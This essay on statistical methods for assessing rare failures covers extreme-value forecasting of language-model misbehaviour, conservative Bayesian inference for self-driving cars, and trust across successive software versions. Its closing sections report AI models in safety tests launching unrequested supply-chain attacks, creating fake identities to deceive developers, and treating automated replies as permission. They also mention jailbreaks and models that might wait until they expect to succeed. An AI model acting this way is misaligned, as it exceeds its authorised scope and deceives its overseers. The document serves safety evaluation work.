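The last row is extreme but has a real counterpart. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that programmers and their tools saved about a billion code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, in 2025. By mid-2026, they were on course for 14 billion in a year. Both people and AI make these changes, so the totals are only a rough sign of how much agents do. If agents' exposure grew that quickly, a 2025 record with no failures would by itself have been consistent with up to about 42 failures in 2026.

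When use doubles each year, the upper bound on the failure rate per hour halves each year, so a company that runs the same ten agents throughout can become steadily more confident about them. But a government worried about one catastrophe anywhere has to multiply that falling bound by the growing number of hours, so its bound on the total risk each year stays the same. The company and the government can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same record is reassuring.

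### Forecasting failures before they happen

Counting failures discards information about how close each response came to failing. A response that narrowly avoided failure and one that was never close to it both count as one clean trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of this information.

Language model outputs are partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability", p. Their five-step method uses the highest values of p measured in a small set of queries to predict how high p will get among many more.

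1. Draw m test queries and estimate p for each one.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This spreads out the tiny probabilities, so that a p of one in a million scores −2.6 and a p of one half scores 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast for n queries, find the score that only one query in n should reach. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
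5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight at the top.

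In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 will have a p of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 at least 1.7%, and one in a million at least 6.5%. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 300 failures in the next 100,000 queries.

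### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to make forecasts, which they compared with the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the test queries instead of the ten highest. The table converts the average forecasting errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

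| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the queries | 50-fold error | 250-fold |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The first row looks poor, but Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts for the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were so small that even huge relative errors made little practical difference. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the method underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

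Measuring p by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so in most of these tests Jones and colleagues instead calculated the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions. This leaves out the many other ways a model can word the same dangerous advice. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest p in that experiment were typically off by a factor of only 1.5.

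Jones and colleagues also looked at whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test set had done so, their forecast of how many would do so in a larger set was typically wrong by a factor of 11, while the baseline was wrong by a factor of more than 12,000. They acknowledge that choosing such an answer isn't the same as seizing power. The comparison still shows how much depends on the assumed shape of the tail, since two reasonable curves fitted to the same queries can differ a thousandfold in their forecasts for untried ones.

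No forecast reached more than about three orders of magnitude beyond its test set, because checking longer ones would have cost too much. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six, twice the longest distance tested, so Jones and colleagues are too optimistic when they think that extending the method to billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to overestimate, and more so as the distance grew.

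### Later methods

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the fixed-sentence shortcut and offer a more efficient way to measure p itself. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary counting needs 10 to 20 times as many samples.

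Their measurements are a good argument against asking each question once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent-looking changes in wording also made a large difference. For one question about belittling people, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². For a paraphrase, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. The first figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but rewording a question can clearly turn a negligible risk into a practical one.

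For their forecasts, Angell and colleagues took 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, put a random 30% of the versions in the test set and predicted the highest p in the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the task was easy because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and almost every question had versions in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

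Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no such access. They send a batch of random prompts, keep the ones with the worst responses, and make small changes to those prompts to produce a new batch whose responses are at least as bad. They repeat this until some responses pass the level they care about, then multiply the fractions from each step to get the overall probability. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final batch passes the level, the overall probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

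Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. The prompts come from a mathematical rule for picking words, not from users, and changing the rule changed the results substantially. They warn that readers should treat the probabilities "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Their method can measure the probability of a very rare event precisely, but only for an operating profile that no customer has.

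### Whether rare failures belong to the same distribution

Jones and colleagues say their forecast depends on the test queries and the later ones coming from the same distribution. They hope past queries will often be representative, but concede that attackers adapt and that people find new uses as models improve. They suggest repeating the forecast with fresh queries during deployment, which would help when use changes gradually.

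The extrapolation also assumes that the worst queries continue the trend of the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose one query in ten million contains a trigger that always makes the model fail, and all other queries follow that trend. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the trigger. If the test misses the trigger, the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast are the same as for a model without a trigger. The forecast is then wrong even though the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as the stated assumption requires.

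Extreme-value forecasts are better suited to failures that become gradually more likely, such as a refusal that weakens as people find more persuasive wording, than to failures with a sudden trigger, such as a leap-day bug or a system that waits to misbehave until it expects to succeed. For gradual failures, a short test yields far more information with these forecasts than with the rule of three. But the forecasts apply only to the kind of behaviour tested, so a model's chance of explaining a dangerous recipe can't be extrapolated to its chance of sabotaging a power grid.

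Williams and colleagues propose another way to find rare failures, by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias. They point out that even this would miss failures that require a new ability if the old conversations give the model no occasion to use it.

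## Prior evidence and the move to a new version

Before anyone counts a system's failure-free hours, its developers have usually reviewed the design, tested the parts and built similar products. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, noted that assessors often combine this evidence rather informally. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), with its least favourable prior, lets an assessor combine it formally while stating only one or two beliefs she can defend.

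### A goal and the confidence in it

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to self-driving cars. The assessor names a goal e, which is the failure rate the developers aimed for, and her prior confidence t that the car's rate is at or below e. After n miles without a death, she wants confidence c that the rate is no higher than some looser limit p. (Since e is a failure rate here, exp stands for the exponential function.)

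Her belief leaves open how good the car is if it meets the goal, and how bad it is if it doesn't. CBI fills both gaps in the way that hurts her claim most:

- If the car meets the goal, its rate is exactly e. Clean miles favour lower rates, so a rate of e gains the least from them.
- If the car misses the goal, its rate is just above p. A rate between e and p would satisfy the claim, and a much higher one would soon show up as deaths.

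That leaves two kinds of car. One with failure rate r completes n miles without a death with probability exp(−rn), so a clean record multiplies the odds on the good car by exp((p − e)n). The odds start at t/(1 − t) and have to reach c/(1 − c):

t/(1 − t) · exp((p − e)n) = c/(1 − c).

Solving for n gives

n = ln[(1 − t)c / (t(1 − c))] / (p − e).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the death rate for human drivers used in the RAND study, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and e to a hundredth of that. With t = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the logarithm is 0.747 and n is 69 million miles. With t = 0.1, the logarithm is 5.14 and n is 476 million. The other rows below come from the same formula.

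| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles corresponds to a prior confidence of just under 50%. Zhao and colleagues point out that RAND's 95% classical confidence level means something different from a 95% Bayesian probability, but people use both to make the same decisions, so the comparison is fair.

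The assessor's confidence affects the required mileage much more than the goal does. If she is 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, she needs 69 million miles. With the same confidence that it is ten times safer, she needs 76 million, and for twice as safe, 137 million. A developer therefore gains little by promising an extreme goal, and a more modest one is easier to defend.

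The goal limits what the assessor can eventually claim. As p approaches e, the denominator p − e shrinks towards zero and the required distance grows without bound. With the original goal and t = 0.9, CBI requires 762 million miles to show that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, while the rule of three requires 2.75 billion. But for a limit only 20% above the goal, CBI requires 34 billion miles and the rule of three 23 billion.

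No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below e. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at or below e, so a prior in which every good car has a rate of exactly e is consistent with everything she believes. That prior gives zero probability to any lower rate, and clean miles can't raise a probability of zero. She can remove this limit by adding another belief. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists some options, such as a probability that the system is perfect or a minimum expected chance that it passes a given number of tests.

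### Whether the prior does all the work

In the 69-million-mile case, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1. The driving multiplies the odds by 2.1, and the rest comes from the assessor's prior judgement. A colleague who starts at 80% confidence needs twice the distance, and one who starts at 95% needs no driving. It is reasonable to object that the assessor had mostly made the decision before the driving began.

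Strigini, one of the paper's authors, accepts that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes his defence of including that confidence anyway. Nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives, so Strigini considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds. Operating experience sometimes adds almost nothing. For example, if engineers are 90% sure that a flight computer fails less than once in ten billion hours, 10,000 hours of failure-free test flights raise their confidence that it meets the usual limit of one failure in a billion hours by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

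Zhao and colleagues also suggest how an assessor could arrive at t. The assessor would estimate what fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs of correctness, were found to be free of dangerous faults after long use, then lower that figure to be cautious. Clean driving in simulation could raise t. They expect the best evidence to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods even when they can't verify the machine learning. In their view, CBI removes the hidden assumptions that come with a mathematically convenient prior. They concede that finding support for strong enough beliefs "requires investigation".

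This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify the 90% prior confidence that the system meets its goal. An assessor would need 29 earlier systems that all met their goal to show from past experience, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of such systems do. Showing that one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion failure-free miles. The prior confidence therefore has to come from an engineering argument about the design, and a regulator who accepts the 69 million miles is mostly accepting that argument.

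For modest targets, a manufacturer can gain the prior confidence from experience. Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles in restricted areas, such as farms or industrial sites, with a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles and a claim of one per 1,000. With t = 0.9, supporting the claim takes about 830 failure-free miles instead of 3,000. Checking that an earlier vehicle met the goal takes 30,000 miles, and a manufacturer could drive that distance with each of 29 earlier vehicles.

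### What one death does

If the car kills someone after its 69 million clean miles, the worst prior changes. It now puts every good car at the lowest possible death rate, because a death is hardest to reconcile with an extremely safe car. A car with a very low rate r has a chance of about rn of causing exactly one death in n miles. Zhao and colleagues set the minimum rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since even perfect software can't stop a tyre or an engine from failing on a motorway.

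After one death, the assessor's guaranteed confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver falls from 95% to less than two in a million. To get back to 95%, the car must complete about 1.56 billion miles in total with no second death, more than 22 times the original distance. Under the classical method, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million.

Much of that increase comes from the assumed minimum, which made no difference while the record was clean. If the assessor could justify a minimum of 10⁻¹² per mile, the total would be about 920 million. With no minimum above zero, she could never regain her confidence after a single death, as happened with the self-driving monitor whose logs left out the kind of error. Hardly anyone who is 90% sure that a car causes at most one death in nine billion miles means that it probably causes one in a million billion. The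 assessor could make this clear by stating another belief, which would reduce the required distance.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the long distances serve public safety because they leave no room for accidental optimism. But the company cannot predict how far it will have to drive. It may believe that the death was bad luck and ask for permission to keep testing. After an extremely long record, the extra distance that one death requires levels off at 1/e, or about 9.2 billion miles, which is the average distance a car exactly at the goal would drive before causing a death.

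### From version A to version B

After a death, a company will usually change the car, and then it has to decide whether the miles driven before the change still count as evidence. Standards for proven-in-use claims normally require the count to restart after a modification. Counting every old mile in full is safe only if the change can't have made anything worse. Zhao and colleagues analyze the cases between these extremes.

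The assessor has stated t, her confidence that the old version, A, meets the goal. She now also states q, her confidence that the failure rate of the new version, B, is no higher than A's. The worst prior for the claim that B's failure rate is at most p has three cases.

| Probability | With t = 0.9 and q = 0.99 | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| q + t − 1 | 89% | At the goal e | At the goal e |
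| 1 − t | 10% | Just above p | Just above p |
| 1 − q | 1% | Almost perfect | Just above p |

After a clean miles on A and b clean miles on B, the odds that B is acceptable are

(q + t − 1) · exp(−e(a + b)) / [(1 − t) · exp(−p(a + b)) + (1 − q) · exp(−pb)].

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. Suppose A has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A (q = 1), the last term disappears, A's miles count in full, and B needs none. If she is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million clean miles. If she is 80% sure, the formula gives 177 million, while Zhao and colleagues report around 170 million.

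The last figure is much higher than the 69 million miles A needed because testing of A started from a 90% belief that it met the goal, and nobody has stated such a belief about B. Confidence in B has to be worked out from two doubts, 10% about A and 20% about the change. In the worst case these don't overlap, which leaves 70% confidence that both versions meet the goal. Testing B from scratch, starting at 70%, would take 194 million miles, so A's record reduces B's requirement a little. If an assessor has separate grounds for being 90% sure that B meets the goal, perhaps because it has the same verified safety subsystem, she can use them, and B will need at most 69 million miles.

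The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. In that case, q is the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous for the car than the old ones.

### When a longer record for A hurts B

More clean miles on A should help B, and at first they do. Eventually the effect reverses.

| Clean miles on A | Clean miles B needs if q = 99% | Clean miles B needs if q = 80% |
|---|---|---|
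| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 167 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |
| 50 billion | 362 million | 662 million |

At 99%, B needs no driving of its own when A has between about 93 million and about 14 billion clean miles. Above that range, each additional billion miles on A adds about ten million miles to what B needs.

A car that only just meets the goal would average more than five deaths over 50 billion miles and would have less than a 0.5% chance of causing none. A clean record over that distance therefore favours the belief that A is almost perfect. In the worst prior, A is almost perfect only if B is unacceptable, so A's record makes it more likely that B is unacceptable. Reducing that probability again requires driving B.

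The reversal arises partly because the assessor has said so little, as few people would believe that an almost perfect predecessor points to a bad successor. It still makes some sense, because the better A turns out to be, the better B must be to count as "no worse than A". Companies are far from the point where the reversal matters in the 99% case, since 14 billion miles is more than 50 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

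### Arguments from a better replacement

Claims that a new system is at least as good as an old one are common in regulation. Zhao and colleagues give the examples of medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to earlier ones and railway systems that are "globally at least equivalent". A proven-in-use claim is another example, in which the comparison is between the old and new plants.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a conservative Bayesian way to assess the reliability of software that is thought to be better than the older system it replaces. Assessors have long used the failure histories of older products to judge mechanical equipment, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that software brings extra difficulties.

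Such an argument can go wrong even when the replacement is certainly better. Suppose an old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands. The new program is also equally likely to be perfect or faulty, but if faulty it fails only once in 1,000 demands. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the new program is faulty is 27%, because faults that rarely cause failures are much more likely to go undetected. Using the old program's prior, which seems cautious because that program was worse, gives a probability of only about 0.004%. The new program's expected failure probability is more than 600 times higher than the old prior gives.

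More recent papers continue to look for ways to use old data as evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that extends CBI to cars that change over time, again by assuming an improvement. A companion paper adds prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps most when the cars have driven little since the change.

Insurers face the same problem because they have to price each new version and each new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats every software release as a sudden change in the insured risk but still pools data across versions and cities. For a city with exposure w, a standard insurance formula gives the city's own record a weight of w/(w + K) and the average of all cities the rest. K is small if cities really differ and large if most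 of the variation is chance. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The cities' own records received weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so the average counted for more than half of every city's estimate. Pooling the data predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone.

This is sensible for common crashes, but it would be a poor basis for reassurance about catastrophes. The model assumes that the effects of different versions follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and its prior gives more weight to standard deviations below about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a release 20 times as dangerous as the average would be six standard deviations out, and the model assigns almost no probability to that. Jang tightened this prior because a looser one gave forecasts for new cities that ranged over several orders of magnitude. The forecasts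 are therefore precise partly because the model assumes that versions are similar.

### Building confidence in stages

A developer can also limit the harm a wrong judgement could do. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call their version of this idea "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, an operator starts with a small deployment and uses CBI to calculate a minimum probability that the next stage will pass without a failure. Each stage without a failure raises that minimum and justifies a larger deployment.

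The question is now about the next stretch of operation rather than a limit on the failure rate, so the worst prior is different. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives answers that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the version of the problem that staged deployment needs. The bad system's failure rate is now whatever value gives the most pessimistic prediction, instead of being fixed just above p. That value is low enough that the system could plausibly have produced the record so far, but high enough to make failure in the next stage a serious risk.

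Suppose an operator is 90% confident that a system practically never fails, and wants at least a 99% chance of completing each new stage without a failure. Under Salako and Muhammad's result, the next stage can be up to 29% as long as the whole record so far, compared with only about 1% under the uniform prior. At the faster rate, a fleet that starts with one million failure-free miles could reach 69 million in 17 stages, or in less than a year and a half if each stage took a month.

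The calculation does not help with the first stage. Before there is any record, the worst case is that the 10% doubt is true and the system fails immediately, so the chance of completing the first stage without a failure could be as low as 90%, however short the stage is. The operator has to limit the harm from an early failure by other means, such as keeping a human driver at the wheel, using slow roads or running a few cars instead of thousands. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* similarly recommends starting with restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. The system must also stay the same across stages. If the company updates the software between them, it has to argue separately for each update that the new version is no worse.

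### Successive AI models

That is the hard part of the argument for AI models, because developers ask people to trust a new model partly because of how the previous one behaved. A trend towards better models doesn't show that the latest one is better. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found them useful for planning tests. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue against using such a trend as evidence of safety, because some updates make a system worse. A forecast from the trend wouldn't reflect a bad update until the next failure came surprisingly early.

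Justifying a high q with a track record of good updates also takes a long time. By the rule of three, showing that at least 99% of updates make a system no worse takes about 300 updates without an exception. An AI company that releases a major model every few months would need most of a century to make that many updates.

Tests by AISI in September 2026 suggest that exceptions do happen. AISI put three OpenAI models through simulated security exercises and counted how often each carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, in which it got malicious code into software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI itself says that Astra does this more often than previous OpenAI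 models.

These rates don't measure how often the models would fail for customers, because AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. The models may also have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently. The zero for GPT-5.5 may be weak evidence of a low failure rate. The other two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48, and if GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, zero failures would leave an upper bound of about 6%. The increase from Sol to Astra is harder to explain by chance.

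Astra, the newer model, did better than Sol on other measures. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The company's system card describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its programming agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts of flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a difference this large would occur only about once in 4,000 comparisons.

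Independent testers have also found improvements. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that gets around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. This is evidence about how well models resist deliberate misuse, and AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

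The results for Astra are compatible because they come from different operating profiles. Astra can be safer than Sol on a company's ordinary programming tasks and more dangerous in a security exercise with its filters off. Socket notes that even in OpenAI's favourable simulation, Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for login credentials. A claim that Astra is "no worse" therefore has to be limited to one kind of failure in one kind of use. An assessor who is 99% sure that Astra is no worse than Sol in office programming has no basis for being equally sure about unauthorised attacks.

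For failures that are only moderately rare, disagreement about q may not matter much. Take a hypothetical claim that a model breaks into an outside system in at most one task per million, with a goal of one per 100 million and 90% prior confidence in that goal. The first model then needs about 755,000 clean tasks. Its successor needs another 206,000 if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, 1.9 million if she is 80% sure, and 3.3 million if she thinks it is a coin toss. A widely used agent could complete any of these numbers quickly, and the developer could introduce it in stages. (This assumes that every task offers an opportunity for the failure and that somebody would notice one.)

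The initial 90% is harder to justify. For cars, Zhao and colleagues hope to base it on a simple, verified subsystem that works whatever the machine learning does. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are filters, monitoring and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what it can reach. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may be needed to prevent harm, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem with human safety drivers, who may trust a car more and watch it less closely as its driving improves. In both cases, changing the main system can weaken a safeguard even if the safeguard itself stays the same, so confidence in it doesn't automatically carry over to the next version.

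### More able, even if better behaved

A new model can cause more failures than its predecessor even if it attempts harm less often, because its attempts may be more likely to succeed. Bouke separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. The first depends largely on the model's disposition, and the second largely on its capability.

Suppose an old model attempts a break-in at one opportunity in 1,000 and lacks the skill to succeed. Over 10,000 opportunities it makes about ten attempts and causes no failures, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Its successor attempts break-ins half as often but always succeeds, so its failure rate is 5 in 10,000. This is above the bound from the old model's record, although the successor's behaviour has improved.

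Capability can jump this sharply between versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which AISI had planted no route for an attack. The models started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

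The test was easier for the models because the network had no security staff to respond to an attack, AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections, and a misconfigured router let the models skip a step. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Sol faced the same network and never succeeded. An attempt that would have failed harmlessly if Sol had made it could therefore be a serious incident if either Astra model made it.

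AISI's figures of 29.2% and 6.3% are for completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its ability to succeed. Willingness explains part of the increase, since AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unauthorised activities, including creating fake identities to deceive developers, at a higher rate than the older models. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

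Astra was more careful in one respect, as it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of those attacks. How often such attacks happen in use will depend on whether anyone reads the requests, which is part of the operating profile.

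A developer who wants to reuse an old model's record should count its blocked and failed attempts too. If the old model made ten harmless attempts in 10,000 opportunities, the developer can ask what would have happened with a more capable model, and a test like Zero Energy can help answer that before release. Even a full count covers only what the old model tried, and it can't reveal a new model that waits to act until it predicts success. AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to what to test for, but it calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".
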